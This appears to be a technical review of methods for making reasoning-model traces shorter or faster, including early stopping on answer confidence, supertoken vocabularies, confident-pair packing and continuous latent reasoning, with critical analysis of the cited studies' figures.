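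Training methods that discourage confident text and those that discourage uncertain text both produce much shorter traces with little loss of accuracy. As with the deletion tests, this makes it hard to attribute the result to the kind of text targeted. A trained model also writes a new trace rather than its old one with gaps. It may check its work less often or take a more direct route, and it drops both confident and uncertain tokens. Training the same model on traces pruned at random to the same length would show how much the entropy rule contributes.

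## Is the text after the answer has settled wasted?

Reasoning models often keep writing after they have reached their final answer. The text after that point makes up between a third and nine-tenths of a trace, depending on the model, the problems and the definition of "settled". By definition, this text doesn't change the answer. It is redundant because it comes after the answer has settled, whether or not its tokens are predictable. It is much easier to identify in a finished trace than while the model is still writing.

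### Cutting a trace short

The tests in the previous section deleted text from inside a finished trace. Truncation, which was used to measure answer confidence in the first section, removes only the end. Scalena and colleagues force the model to answer after the first sentence of a trace, then after the second, and so on. The answer confidence $p_i$ is the probability of the forced answer's first token after $i$ sentences, so $p_0$ is the confidence with no reasoning.

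The table shows how this might look for the earlier problem about pens, where the right answer is 39. The confidence values are invented.

| Last sentence kept | Forced answer | Answer confidence |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | 40 | 0.25 |
| 17 × 24 = 408. | 41 | 0.45 |
| 408 − 18 = 390. | 39 | 0.96 |
| 390 ÷ 10 = 39. | 39 | 0.99 |
| Wait, let me check 17 × 24. | 39 | 0.97 |
| 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, so 408 is right. | 39 | 0.99 |

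The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise in confidence:

$$i^* = \arg\max_{i}\,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

Here it is the second sentence, with a rise of 0.51. The trace doesn't state the answer until the third sentence, but the model can do the last division in a single pass. A forced answer counts as a confident guess if $p_i$ is above the midpoint between $p_0$ and the final confidence, which is 0.62 in this example. A confident guess that differs from the final answer is a mid-guess.

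Scalena and colleagues applied the method to gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B on mathematics, logic and science questions. Confidence usually rose abruptly. In gpt-oss-20b's traces on MATH-500, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so one sentence largely settled the answer. Gemma often reached that sentence after 13% to 23% of its tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. In every trace they analyzed, confidence then stayed above the midpoint until the end.

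These figures don't describe all traces, because the researchers excluded three kinds:

- Traces for problems the model could answer correctly without reasoning. The whole trace is arguably unnecessary there, so leaving these out lowers the measured waste.
- Traces that raised the probability of the correct answer by less than 0.5. This favors traces that end with the right answer.
- Traces in which two different answers began with the same token. If the final answer is 49 and an earlier guess was 420, both may start with "4", and the first token's probability can't tell them apart. This affected about 9% of traces overall, but 57% of Gemma's on the 2025 AIME.

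### Corrupting the text on either side

Scalena and colleagues tested whether the two parts of a trace matter differently by changing some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's AIME traces by up to 5 in either direction. In one condition, they kept only the text up to the boundary and changed numbers in it. In the other, they kept the whole trace and changed only numbers after the boundary.

| Numbers changed | Answer kept, changes before the boundary (%) | Answer kept, changes after it (%) |
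|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61 | 95 |
| 50% | 27 | 72 |

The early text clearly determines the answer, but the comparison exaggerates how much more it matters than the later text. When the researchers corrupted the later text, the model still had the clean early text, which was enough to give the answer. But they removed the later text before corrupting the early text, which left the model with no clean copy of either. A fairer test would corrupt the early text and leave the rest intact.

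A model might well recover the answer from the end of a trace alone, because the end usually contains the answer too. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Thinking is Enough?* that the last 5% of QwQ-32B's correct traces on MATH-500 was always enough to recover the right answer. So either the text before the answer settles or the text after it may be enough on its own.

The model still uses the text written after the answer has settled, since corrupting half the numbers in that text changed the answer in 28% of runs. The text normally makes no difference because it is consistent with what came before.

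### Four definitions of "settled"

Other studies also force answers partway through a trace but define the settling point differently. Xu, He and colleagues (*Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, 2026) requested a trial answer every 128 tokens and measured the average entropy of its tokens. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, 2026) recorded the forced answer after each sentence and found where it last changed. Zhai and colleagues looked for the first point at which the forced answer was correct.

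| Study | What it tracks | When the answer counts as settled | Share of trace after that (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalena and colleagues | Probability of the forced answer | Largest rise | 77–87 (Gemma), 32–57 (gpt-oss-20b) |
| Xu and colleagues | Entropy of the forced answer | Shift from high to low entropy | 66–70 (easy), 44–48 (hard) |
| Datta and colleagues | The forced answer itself | Last change | 32–67 (three hard tests) |
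| Zhai and colleagues | Whether the forced answer is right | First correct answer | 61–93 |

The last row has the highest figures partly because it uses the loosest definition. It counts the first sentence at which the forced answer is right, even if the answer is wrong at the next sentence and right again later. Such flips are common. Datta and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B's forced answers on mathematics problems briefly changed, then changed back, about three times per trace.

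Zhai and colleagues also kept only correct traces and included problems the model could solve without reasoning. In six of their eight combinations of model and benchmark, the median trace needed only its first step. In many of these cases, the model probably solved the problem itself when forced to answer, rather than reading the solution from that step. When GPT-4o-mini read the same partial traces instead, the share of unneeded steps fell to between 31% and 60%. For Qwen3-30B-Thinking on MATH-500, it fell from 91% to 31%.

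Datta and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B's forced answer changed in only 32% of queries, and that the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. But those queries included choosing a software tool from a list, where the answer changed about 2% of the time, and multiple-choice questions, where it changed 41% of the time. On mathematics problems, the answer changed in 81% of traces, or 77% after the researchers discounted brief flips, so "decide early" is a fair description of tool selection but not of mathematics.

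Difficulty affects when the answer settles in most of these studies. Xu and colleagues found that it settled 30% to 34% of the way through traces on easy problems and 52% to 56% on hard ones. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, instead trained small classifiers to read the answer from the internal activations of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test where many questions only require recall, the classifiers identified the final answer long before a reader of the trace could. The effect was weaker on GPQA-Diamond's graduate-level science questions.

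Scalena and colleagues, by contrast, found that the model family mattered more than the task. This may be because they excluded problems the model could solve without reasoning, which removed many of the easy ones.

The studies agree more closely that answers settle abruptly, though one piece of evidence is weaker than it looks. Xu and colleagues lined up the entropy curves at each one's steepest fall before averaging them, so the average would show a sharp drop even if entropy fell in many small, irregular steps. The 4.6-to-1 ratio between the largest and second-largest rises is better evidence, as is the accuracy of the trial answers, which rose from below 20% before the shift to above 60% after it.

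### An uncertain next word and a settled answer

All four measurements in the table concern the answer, not the next token of the trace. Wang, McInerney and colleagues (2025) compared the two directly in *EAT*. After each paragraph of a trace, they calculated the entropy of the next token twice, once with the trace continuing as normal and once with the end-of-thinking marker inserted. Both calculations used the same preceding text, and each took one forward pass.

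With the marker, entropy fell, then leveled off at about the point where accuracy did, as estimated by sampling 128 answers after each paragraph. Without it, entropy was noisy and had no clear relationship with accuracy. The evidence comes from example questions, not a correlation across a whole benchmark, but it shows that entropy with the marker can reflect whether the model is ready to answer, while entropy without it reflects what the model might write next in its reasoning.

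Scalena and colleagues counted sentences with "wait", "but", "check" or "let's" among their first three words and found them about as common after the commitment boundary as before it. Words like "wait" tend to be uncertain tokens, so a trace can keep producing forks in its wording after the answer has settled. In the pen example, "Wait, let me check 17 × 24" opens with a high-entropy token while the answer confidence is 0.97.

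Boppana and colleagues seem to disagree. They found that backtracking and "aha" moments occurred almost only in responses where the classifiers detected a large shift in the model's answer, and concluded that these moments reflect real uncertainty. But they compared different responses, while Scalena and colleagues compared earlier and later parts of the same response. Because of the exclusions, every trace in Scalena and colleagues' study included a large rise in answer confidence. Hedging can therefore be a sign that the model had trouble with a problem without showing that it still does.

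In a long calculation, the reverse happens, and the model generates tokens confidently while the answer is still unsettled. Zhai and colleagues describe a base-conversion problem that DeepSeek-R1 solved in 45 steps, each adding a substitution. No shorter piece of the trace was enough to produce the right answer. They didn't measure token entropy, but most of the symbols in such a calculation should be predictable from the previous line.

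Confident text must also often come before the answer settles. If half the tokens in a trace are near-deterministic and the answer settles 68% of the way through, only 32% of the tokens come after that point, so at least 18% of all the tokens must be near-deterministic and come before it. Nobody seems to have published the actual share of near-deterministic tokens on each side.

Waste at the end of a trace is therefore weak evidence that confident tokens are redundant. Cutting the end removes both uncertain and confident tokens, and it leaves the confident calculations that produced the answer.

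### Stopping without hindsight

The shares in the table above come from complete traces. A program that stops a model early has to decide when to stop without knowing whether the current answer will be the last. Zhai and colleagues tried a crude rule that stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as two consecutive steps ended with the same number. The rule cut the text by 68%, but accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 72.5% to 32.5%, because the model often restates an intermediate result before using it.

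Xu and colleagues use a more careful rule from statistics called CUSUM, for "cumulative sum", which engineers use to detect faults in a process. Using 100 sample traces, they estimate how often each level of answer entropy occurs before the shift ($f_0$) and after it ($f_1$). During generation, each new entropy reading $H_i$ updates a score:

$$S_i = \max\left(0,\; S_{i-1} + \ln\frac{f_1(H_i)}{f_0(H_i)}\right)$$

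The program stops the trace when the score reaches a threshold $h$. Suppose a low reading is four times as likely after the shift as before it, and a high reading is four times as likely before. Each low reading then adds ln 4, or 1.39, to the score, and each high reading subtracts 1.39. If the score starts at zero and the threshold is 4, the program stops after three low readings in a row, but a low reading followed by a high one returns the score to zero.

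The threshold also limits false alarms. If the shift never came, the program would run for at least $e^h$ readings on average before stopping. For $h = 4$, this minimum is 55 readings, or about 7,000 tokens. That is too few for competition problems on which these models wrote 13,000 to 23,000 tokens. Raising $h$ to 5.2 increases the minimum to about 23,000 tokens and requires only one more low reading before stopping.

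This calculation assumes that successive readings are independent, which they aren't. A model that is confident in a wrong answer may give low readings for a long time before it finds the mistake, and no threshold on confidence alone can distinguish this from confidence in a right answer.

The table compares CUSUM with two earlier rules. DEER stops at the first trial answer with high enough confidence, and Dynasor stops when trial answers repeat. The figures are averages over three models on the 2024 and 2025 AIME and GPQA-Diamond.

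| Stopping rule | Accuracy (%) | Tokens | Tokens saved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3 | 13,814 | – |
| CUSUM | 63.1 | 12,413 | 10 |
| DEER | 59.8 | 12,558 | 9 |
| Dynasor | 58.7 | 12,608 | 9 |

Xu and colleagues report the saving as 11.1%, but their averages give about 10%. Both figures are much smaller than the 44% to 48% of text that came after the shift on hard problems, and accuracy still fell by 1.3 points. DEER and Dynasor saved slightly less and lost 4.6 and 5.6 points of accuracy, so waiting for sustained evidence matters. Generating trial answers takes time, but the average time per problem in one AIME test still fell from 504 to 419 seconds.

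EAT avoids writing trial answers altogether. It inserts the end-of-thinking marker after each paragraph, usually with "The final answer:", and measures the entropy of the single token that would follow. This costs about as much as generating one extra token. The program keeps a running average $M$ and a running variance $V$, updating each with weight $\alpha$, typically 0.2:

$$M \leftarrow (1-\alpha)M + \alpha H, \qquad V \leftarrow (1-\alpha)V + \alpha (H - M)^2$$

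The method stops the reasoning when $V$ falls below a threshold, so the entropy must be steady, not merely low. On MATH-500 and the 2025 AIME, this achieved the same accuracy as giving every question the same token limit, with 13% to 21% fewer tokens. The method could also use a 1.5B model to process a 70B model's trace and determine when to stop it, so it doesn't need access to the larger model's probabilities.

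EAT works less well on questions the model can't solve, because the entropy never settles and the model uses its whole token budget. For the GPQA-Diamond results, Wang, McInerney and colleagues kept only questions on which the model eventually gave the right answer more than 80% of the time.

Classifiers that use the model's activations can save more tokens, but they lose more accuracy. Scalena and colleagues trained one to detect when gpt-oss-20b had reached its final answer on MATH-500. Stopping at the classifier's first signal saved 39% of the tokens and lowered accuracy by about 9 points from the full-trace level of 80%, preserving 89% of it. Waiting for five signals in a row saved 26% of the tokens and preserved 98% of the full-trace accuracy.

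Their headline saving of "up to 55%" is a median from a check of where the classifier fired, not from these accuracy tests. For Gemma, the classifier fired before the boundary in 16% of the MATH-500 traces and never fired in another 25%. Datta and colleagues report a milder tradeoff for Qwen3-4B, saving about 500 tokens per query with an accuracy loss of under 2%. Boppana and colleagues saved up to 80% of tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with accuracy similar to that of the full traces.

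Some rules use the entropy of the trace's own tokens, but for a different purpose. Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *Think Just Enough*, average token entropy over a complete first attempt and let the model continue only if the average is high. They report savings of 25% to 50%, but the AIME figures are all multiples of 1/30, so they look like the share of questions that stopped early rather than a count of tokens. The rule from Guan and colleagues, described earlier, instead stops a trace when its recent token entropy is unusually high, because they think a surge of "wait" and "but" means the model is stuck.

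One rule therefore stops when token entropy is low, and the other stops when it is high. Both can work because low average entropy suggests that the attempt went well, while a sudden rise suggests that more writing won't help. Neither rule is designed to detect whether the answer has settled.

### Late checking as insurance

A defender of long traces can reply that most checks find nothing, but an occasional one catches an error, and the model can't predict which one will. On this view, a check isn't useless just because the answer turned out to be right.

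The way these studies define the settling point hides the value of checking. If a check overturns a wrong answer, the answer settles only then, so the check counts as useful reasoning before the settling point. The only checks left after that point are those that didn't change the answer. To measure the value of checking fairly, one has to start when the model first becomes confident and see whether later checks change its answer.

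In Scalena and colleagues' data, 1,789 of 4,366 gpt-oss-20b traces on MATH-500 (41%) contained at least one mid-guess, a high-confidence answer that the model later replaced. On GPQA-Diamond the share was 65%. Given how often the full traces were right, most of the replacements were probably corrections, which stopping at the first confident answer would have prevented.

These percentages overstate how often deliberate checking corrects a wrong answer. A guess forced partway through the reasoning can be just an intermediate value. In the pen problem, for instance, a model that is stopped before the final division might confidently answer 390. The exclusions also removed problems the model could solve immediately, where early guesses are more often right. DEER gives a more cautious estimate, since it lost 4.6 points by stopping at a confident trial answer.

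Sharma and Chopra compared accuracy after one attempt of up to 8,192 tokens with accuracy after three further rounds of reasoning. Across three models and three tests, the extra rounds added between 3 and 14 points. For gpt-oss-120b on the 2025 AIME, accuracy rose from 77% to 90%, so the model recovered more than half of the questions it had missed. For gpt-oss-20b on GPQA-Diamond, it rose only from 62% to 65%. Some first attempts may have been unfinished, not wrong, in which case the extra rounds completed the work instead of checking it.

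Checking can also do harm. Guan and colleagues show a geometry problem on which the model found the right answer, made a small arithmetic slip while verifying it, and then got lost trying to resolve the contradiction. Wang, McInerney and colleagues found that accuracy on some science questions declined as the reasoning went on. Guan and colleagues use such cases to argue for early stopping, but they also warn that methods based on trial answers can cut a model off before it corrects itself.

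The net value of checking depends on three rates. Let $q$ be the chance that the model's confident answer is wrong, $r$ the chance that more work corrects a wrong answer, and $b$ the chance that it spoils a right one. The change in accuracy is

$$q\,r - (1-q)\,b$$

If 20% of confident answers are wrong, and further work corrects a tenth of those but spoils 1% of the correct ones, accuracy rises by 2.0 − 0.8 = 1.2 points. If it spoils 2.5% of the correct ones, the gain disappears. None of these studies reports all three rates, but CUSUM's loss of 1.3 points suggests that the text it removed helped slightly on hard problems.

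A check can also improve a response without changing the forced answer. Wang, McInerney and colleagues illustrate overthinking with a model that was asked for the first seven digits of pi. In its first paragraph, the model gave 3.141592 but miscounted those seven digits as eight. It then rechecked the answer for more than ten paragraphs and corrected the count along the way. The final response added the first seven digits after the decimal point, in case the user had meant those. The model could have done all this in far less text.

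Zhai and colleagues argue that training makes long traces inevitable. In their mathematical model, a problem requires $K$ successful steps, each attempt at a step succeeds with probability $p$, and the reward depends only on the final answer. They state a theorem that no strategy with a finite average length is optimal, because one more attempt can always help and never lowers the reward.

As stated, the theorem is wrong. If a model can detect its $K$th successful step and stops there, it always gets the reward and needs only $K/p$ attempts on average, which is six if $K = 3$ and $p = 0.5$. The proof fails because it assumes that the number of attempts doesn't depend on whether they succeed.

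The conclusion does hold for a model that can't recognize a right answer. Any fixed number of attempts leaves some chance of failure, and another attempt reduces it, so the model should keep working if there is no penalty for length. This is the mathematical form of the insurance argument.

Longer outputs cost more to generate, so Zhai and colleagues recommend penalizing length in the training reward. The size of the penalty determines which checks are worthwhile. If 500 tokens of checking raise accuracy by 1.2 percentage points, each additional correct answer takes about 42,000 tokens.

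## Can predictable phrases be packed into fewer tokens?

Packing writes the same words in fewer steps, whereas deleting text and stopping early shorten a trace by leaving something out. If a model's vocabulary had a single entry for "Wait, hold on", the model could write the phrase in one forward pass instead of four, and later tokens could still attend to it. Zhao and colleagues gave three reasoning models 250 such entries, called supertokens, and their traces became 8.1% shorter on average. That is a small reduction if half of all tokens are near-deterministic. It is small because most of those tokens are predictable from their context but don't belong to a phrase that recurs across traces.

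### How to make a supertoken

Most vocabularies come from an algorithm called byte-pair encoding (BPE). It starts with single bytes, counts every pair of neighboring tokens in a large sample of text, and joins the most frequent pair into a new token wherever it occurs. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Ordinary BPE splits the text at spaces first, so no token can span two words.

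*SuperBPE* (Liu, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) lifts that restriction partway through training. The algorithm first learns words and parts of words, then joins whole words into phrases. The sentence "By the way, I am a fan of the Milky Way" takes 13 tokens with ordinary BPE and 7 with SuperBPE. With a vocabulary of 200,000 entries, SuperBPE encoded general text in up to 33% fewer tokens than ordinary BPE.

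Many of the tokens the new vocabulary removes are easy to predict. "The", "of" and "to" appeared as separate tokens about a tenth as often, because they were now included in longer entries such as "by the way". A model trained with the new vocabulary made fewer very confident predictions than one trained with the old vocabulary, which fits the earlier point that the share of near-deterministic tokens depends partly on the tokenizer.

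Zhao and colleagues applied the algorithm to reasoning models that already existed:

1. Each model writes traces for questions from OpenThoughts3, a public collection of reasoning problems.
2. The algorithm joins frequent sequences in those traces. No single trace can add more than 10 to a sequence's count, so one repetitive trace can't dominate.
3. A filter keeps only sequences that fit one of four patterns: a phrase starting with a capital letter, punctuation followed by a line break, a comma and the words after it, or a space and a single digit.
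4. The 250 most frequent sequences join the vocabulary, which grows from 151,669 to 151,919 entries for the Qwen models.
5. Each new entry starts with the average of the vectors the model already uses for its parts. Random starting vectors didn't train stably.
6. The model trains once on about 114,000 traces rewritten with the new entries. This updates the new entries, the first three layers and the last layer.

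The researchers selected the supertokens by frequency and the filter, and checked their entropy afterwards, although the paper's title calls them "entropy-guided". The filter is meant to leave phrases that people can recognize as steps in reasoning. It keeps "Let's check" and drops "is the" and "of the", although both are more frequent. It also drops the merge of "impl" and "ies" into "implies".

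### What the three models saved

The researchers tested the models on five mathematics benchmarks: the 2024 and 2025 AIME, MATH-500, Minerva and OlympiadBench. As a control, they trained each model on the same data without adding supertokens. The table gives averages over the five benchmarks.

| Model | Original tokens | Control tokens | Tokens with supertokens | Change from original (%) | Accuracy (%) |
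|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 10,046 | 10,210 | 9,379 | −6.6 | 63.4 → 64.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 11,638 | 11,528 | 10,910 | −6.3 | 72.7 → 73.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 6,541 | 6,510 | 5,789 | −11.5 | 56.4 → 55.9 |

The control changed the average length by less than 2% for every model, so the training data alone didn't shorten the traces.

Similar averages don't prove that accuracy stayed the same, especially on tests with 30 questions. Zhao and colleagues therefore ran an equivalence test on each of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark. A combination passed only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the change in accuracy lay within 2 percentage points of zero. QwQ-32B passed on MATH-500 and OlympiadBench, and Qwen3-30B-A3B passed on MATH-500. Eleven combinations were inconclusive. On the 2025 AIME, for instance, the interval for the DeepSeek model ran from a loss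 of 11 points to a gain of 9.

The remaining combination, the DeepSeek model on MATH-500, showed a real loss, from 78.1% to 74.8%. The researchers don't identify the cause, but in their control, the same training without supertokens lowered the score to 75.2%, so most of the loss seems to come from the additional training rather than the new vocabulary.

Time per problem fell by about 14% for QwQ-32B, 13% for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 5% for the DeepSeek model. These reductions don't closely match the reductions in tokens. On the 2024 AIME, the DeepSeek model generated 17% fewer tokens but took the same time as before, while on Minerva, Qwen3-30B-A3B generated under 1% fewer and finished 13% sooner. Something other than trace length evidently affected the timings.

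### Did the models write the same amount of text?

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models express the same reasoning in fewer tokens. Their figures for how often the models used supertokens allow a rough check. Each supertoken stands for at least two ordinary tokens, so if a fraction $a$ of a trace's tokens are supertokens, the same text would take at least $1 + a$ times as many ordinary tokens.

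On Minerva, 9.7% of Qwen3-30B-A3B's tokens were supertokens, and its traces averaged 3,571 tokens. The same text would take at least 3,917 ordinary tokens, but the original model used only 3,595. The model with supertokens must therefore have written about 9% more text, which used up nearly all the saving. The DeepSeek model did the same on OlympiadBench. But on the 2024 AIME, packing alone would explain its 17% token reduction only if its supertokens averaged about 2.7 ordinary tokens each, so it probably wrote less text.

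In the training experiments, the researchers also tried LoRA, a method that uses fewer resources because it leaves the original weights alone and trains small additions to them. With LoRA, 7.7% of QwQ-32B's tokens on the 2024 AIME were supertokens, yet its traces were about as long as before (14,109 tokens, compared with 14,082). Zhao and colleagues infer that using supertokens and compressing with them are separate skills. But a supertoken always shortens the passage it appears in, so by the same arithmetic the model must have written at least 8% more text. It is unclear why LoRA had that effect.

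Where the amount of text stayed about the same, the experiment gives some evidence on whether stock phrases help as filler. A supertoken keeps the words in the trace but removes the forward passes that would have generated the rest of the phrase. If the model had been doing important computation during those passes, accuracy should have fallen. The three combinations that passed the equivalence test suggest that it wasn't, at least for phrases this short.

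### A ceiling of 14% or 8%?

Zhao and colleagues used their entropy measurements for QwQ-32B, described earlier, to estimate how much the method could save. The supertokens covered 15.2% of positions, and tokens that continue a phrase mostly had less entropy than ordinary text, especially in long phrases. The researchers calculated a ceiling,

$$\Delta = \rho\left(1 - \frac{h}{\log_2 |V|}\right)$$

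where $\rho$ is the share of positions covered, $h$ is the average entropy at those positions and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The average was about 1.07 bits, and the maximum for this vocabulary is 17.2 bits, so

$$\Delta = 15.2\% \times \left(1 - \frac{1.07}{17.2}\right) \approx 14.3\%$$

This is too generous, because a packed phrase still costs one token. Replacing "Let" and "'s" with "Let's" covers two positions but saves only one. If the phrases have an average length of $L$ ordinary tokens, the saving is

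$$s = \rho\left(1 - \frac{1}{L}\right)$$

In a sample of 2,000 traces, 7.0% of tokens opened a phrase and 8.2% continued one, so the average phrase had 15.2/7.0, or 2.17, tokens. Replacing each phrase with one supertoken eliminates only the tokens that continue it, for a saving of 8.2%. When the researchers re-encoded 200 existing traces with the supertokens, they measured a saving of 7.6%, close to this corrected figure and only about half of 14.3%.

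Supertokens are short on average, and most join just two ordinary tokens, so the large reductions in entropy for long phrases apply to few tokens.

The entropy term in the ceiling has little effect. Merged positions use 6% of the vocabulary's maximum entropy, and ordinary positions, at 1.27 bits, use 7%. By this standard, nearly all text is compressible, whether or not it contains stock phrases. Entropy also doesn't affect the number of tokens saved, since joining two tokens always removes one. Entropy matters because a model has to select a whole supertoken in one step. By the chain rule, any uncertainty about the end of the phrase moves to its start, where the model now has to select between "Let's check" and "Let's assume".

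### Why most confident tokens can't be packed this way

Suppose half of QwQ-32B's tokens are near-deterministic, as in the AIME measurement for Qwen3-8B. Packing would remove at most 8 of those 50 percentage points, even if every token that continues a supertoken were near-deterministic.

Part of the gap comes from the filter. Without it, 1,000 merges would shorten existing traces by 18% or 28%, according to two figures in the paper. But when Zhao and colleagues trained QwQ-32B with an unfiltered vocabulary, early versions wrote 25% more tokens than before, and average accuracy fell from 63% to 40%. The researchers attribute this to each packed sequence now having two spellings. For example, the model could write a space and a zero as one token or as two, and it split its probability between them.

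A lighter filter, which dropped only sequences without letters, avoided the collapse. It produced 561 new entries and would have shortened existing traces by 11.8%. In use, the model saved 8.5% of tokens compared with the control, only 1 point more than with the original 250 entries, and its average accuracy was 0.8 points lower.

Most of the gap exists because text can be near-deterministic in one trace without recurring in others. A vocabulary entry is useful only if the same sequence appears in many traces. In the earlier example about pens, the model writes "408 − 18 = 390" and then starts the next line with "390". The second "390" is a copy, so the model is nearly certain of each digit. But other problems have other numbers, and a vocabulary can't include an entry for every result a model might need to repeat.

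The same is true of the earlier algebra line, in which the model writes "Wait, hold on" and then substitutes x = 3 into x² − 5x + 6. Supertokens would shorten "Wait, hold on" from four tokens to one and might join some of the spaces to digits. They couldn't compress the copied polynomial as a whole, and "9 − 15 + 6" is predictable only after substituting 3 for x.

The formula gives a ceiling of 14.9% for mathematics, 13.6% for code and 11.5% for science. The real savings would presumably also be lower for code and science, but the researchers tested only mathematics.

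### Phrases that recur within one text

A vocabulary that changes with the text can pack some of the copied material into fewer tokens. *zip2zip++* (Geng, Gentilini and colleagues, 2026) builds on a method that uses Lempel–Ziv–Welch compression, a standard way of shrinking computer files. The program moves through the text and records each new sequence as a temporary token, which can replace the sequence when it recurs. A small additional network computes a vector for each temporary token from the vectors of its parts.

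These entries grow one token at a time. The first time a polynomial recurs, the program can pack its symbols only in pairs, and one token covers the whole expression only after several more repetitions. A result the model has just calculated for the first time can't be packed at all, no matter how confidently the model generates it.

The original zip2zip used up to 40% fewer tokens, but its predictions became noticeably worse, and it did much worse on some tasks. Geng and colleagues recovered about half of the lost quality at a similar rate of compression on general text. Among other changes, they stopped merging digits, because merged digits hurt accuracy disproportionately. As a result, some of the most predictable text in a mathematical trace, including the second "390", can't be packed into fewer tokens.

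### Packing whatever the model is sure of

In *SuperThoughts* (Xiong, Garg and colleagues, 2026), the model can pack any two neighboring tokens, whether or not the pair recurs, if it is confident enough of the second. The main network predicts one token, and a small one-layer module then predicts the next. If the module gives its first choice a probability of at least 99.9%, the model accepts both tokens and combines them into a single vector, which becomes the next input. Otherwise, the model discards the module's prediction, and the main network predicts that token in the next step.

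The table shows the results on MATH-500 for two Qwen2.5-Math models. Steps are averages over correct answers.

| Model | Tokens packed | Accuracy (%) | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 72.4 | 494 |
| 1.5B | Confident pairs | 73.0 | 315 |
| 1.5B | Every pair | 55.6 | 230 |
| 7B | None | 83.0 | 539 |
| 7B | Confident pairs | 81.0 | 335 |
| 7B | Every pair | 72.4 | 252 |

Packing confident pairs saved 36% to 38% of the steps, more than four times the average saving from supertokens. The saving was usually smaller on other benchmarks and at stricter thresholds. The two methods aren't directly comparable, because these traces are only about 500 tokens long and come from models that don't write long chains of thought. If each step writes one token, plus a second whenever the module is confident, a fall from 539 to 335 steps means that about 61% of steps wrote a second token. That rate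 fits the earlier measurements of token entropy. In Ko and colleagues' seven models, the leading token had more than 99.9% of the probability at 52% to 70% of positions.

Packing every pair, with no confidence check, lowered the 1.5B model's score by 17 points and the 7B model's by 11. The small module can't replace a full forward pass when the second token is hard to predict.

Running time fell somewhat less than the number of steps, because the extra module takes time to run. In one test, the 7B model took 33% fewer steps but only 26% less time. A 14B model, for which the module is a smaller part of the total work, took 28% less time with a similar reduction in steps.

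Supertokens, zip2zip++ and SuperThoughts all leave a complete trace that a person can read, because every packed unit converts back into ordinary words.

### Continuous states instead of words

A more radical approach replaces words with vectors called continuous states. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, argue that most tokens in a trace make the text fluent and contribute little to the reasoning. In their method, Coconut, the model uses the output of its top layer directly as the next input, without choosing a token. They train it in stages, each replacing one more written step with continuous states.

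Unlike a filler dot, a continuous state carries a result from the top layer back to the bottom, so it can support a calculation whose later steps depend on earlier ones. It may also hold several possible next steps at once, whereas a written token commits the model to one.

*MUX* (Suleymanzade, Gozeten and colleagues, 2026) gives each state a more specific target. It divides a written trace into short spans and trains each state to match a weighted mixture of the tokens in one span. For "4+4=8", equal weights would give "4" two-fifths of the mixture and each other symbol one-fifth, whatever their order. MUX can instead make each weight 0.9 times the one before it, so that the two 4s together get 44% of the mixture, the plus sign 22%, the equals sign 18% and the 8 16%. No other arrangement of these symbols gives the same percentages, so the mixture determines the span.

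The table compares continuous states with written traces. The GSM8K rows for MUX come from models trained on terse, equation-like solutions. ProsQA is a logic test that requires finding a path through a network of statements.

| Method | Model | Test | No reasoning (%) | Written trace (%) | Continuous states (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | GPT-2 | GSM8K | 16.5 | 42.9 | 34.1 |
| Coconut | GPT-2 | ProsQA | 76.7 | 77.5 | 97.0 |
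| MUX | GPT-2 | GSM8K | 19.1 | 44.1 | 48.1 |
| MUX | Llama-3.2-1B | GSM8K | 30.9 | 61.6 | 56.7 |
| MUX | Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K | 38.3 | 71.5 | 65.0 |
| MUX | Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 39.5 | 71.7 | 68.1 |

Coconut cut the number of generated tokens from 25 to 8 on GSM8K and from 49 to 14 on ProsQA. MUX used six states per problem. Suleymanzade and colleagues report that this is 2.4 times fewer reasoning tokens than in the terse solutions and 5.9 times fewer than in solutions written in ordinary sentences.

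Coconut's large gain on ProsQA isn't good evidence that continuous states help. Hao and colleagues trained a model in the same stages without these states, and it still scored 95.5%. On GSM8K, the model without them scored only 21.6%, so the states did help there. MUX beat written reasoning with GPT-2, but with the three Llama models it scored 4 to 7 points lower than written reasoning on GSM8K.

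These GSM8K and ProsQA traces are all much shorter than a reasoning model's. Xiong and colleagues tried to train CODI, a related method, on their own data, which has written traces of hundreds of tokens, and it got 0.1% of answers right. A competition problem on which QwQ-32B writes 14,000 tokens would be a much harder test.

Continuous states also make the reasoning harder to read. Coconut's states aren't meant to correspond to words. MUX's states can be compared with tokens, and for the 1B Llama model, the five tokens closest to each state included 69% of those in the matching span. The mixture used as a training target determines the span exactly, but the model's learned state only approximates that mixture. Suleymanzade and colleagues warn against treating the decoded words as a verbatim record of the reasoning.

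## Can a smaller model write the predictable tokens?

Supertokens and continuous states save time by changing the units of a trace. Another approach keeps the same tokens but has a smaller, faster model write the easy ones. On competition mathematics, a token proposed by a 1.5B model had, on average, about a 92% chance of passing a 7B reasoning model's check, provided the tokens before it had passed. The 7B model still had to process every token, so this approach saves waiting time without shortening the text.

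### Guess first, check afterwards

To generate one token, a chip has to read all of a model's weights from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. Once it has read them, it can process several tokens in almost the same time as one. Sah (2026), in *Beneath the Tokens*, timed this on an Nvidia GPU running Gemma 4 E4B. The dominant matrix operation took 2.777 milliseconds when the model wrote one token at a time and 2.784 milliseconds when it checked two proposed tokens in the same pass.

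A model writing alone can't use this spare capacity, because it needs each token before it can predict the next. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, get around the problem with a small draft model. Each round has four steps:

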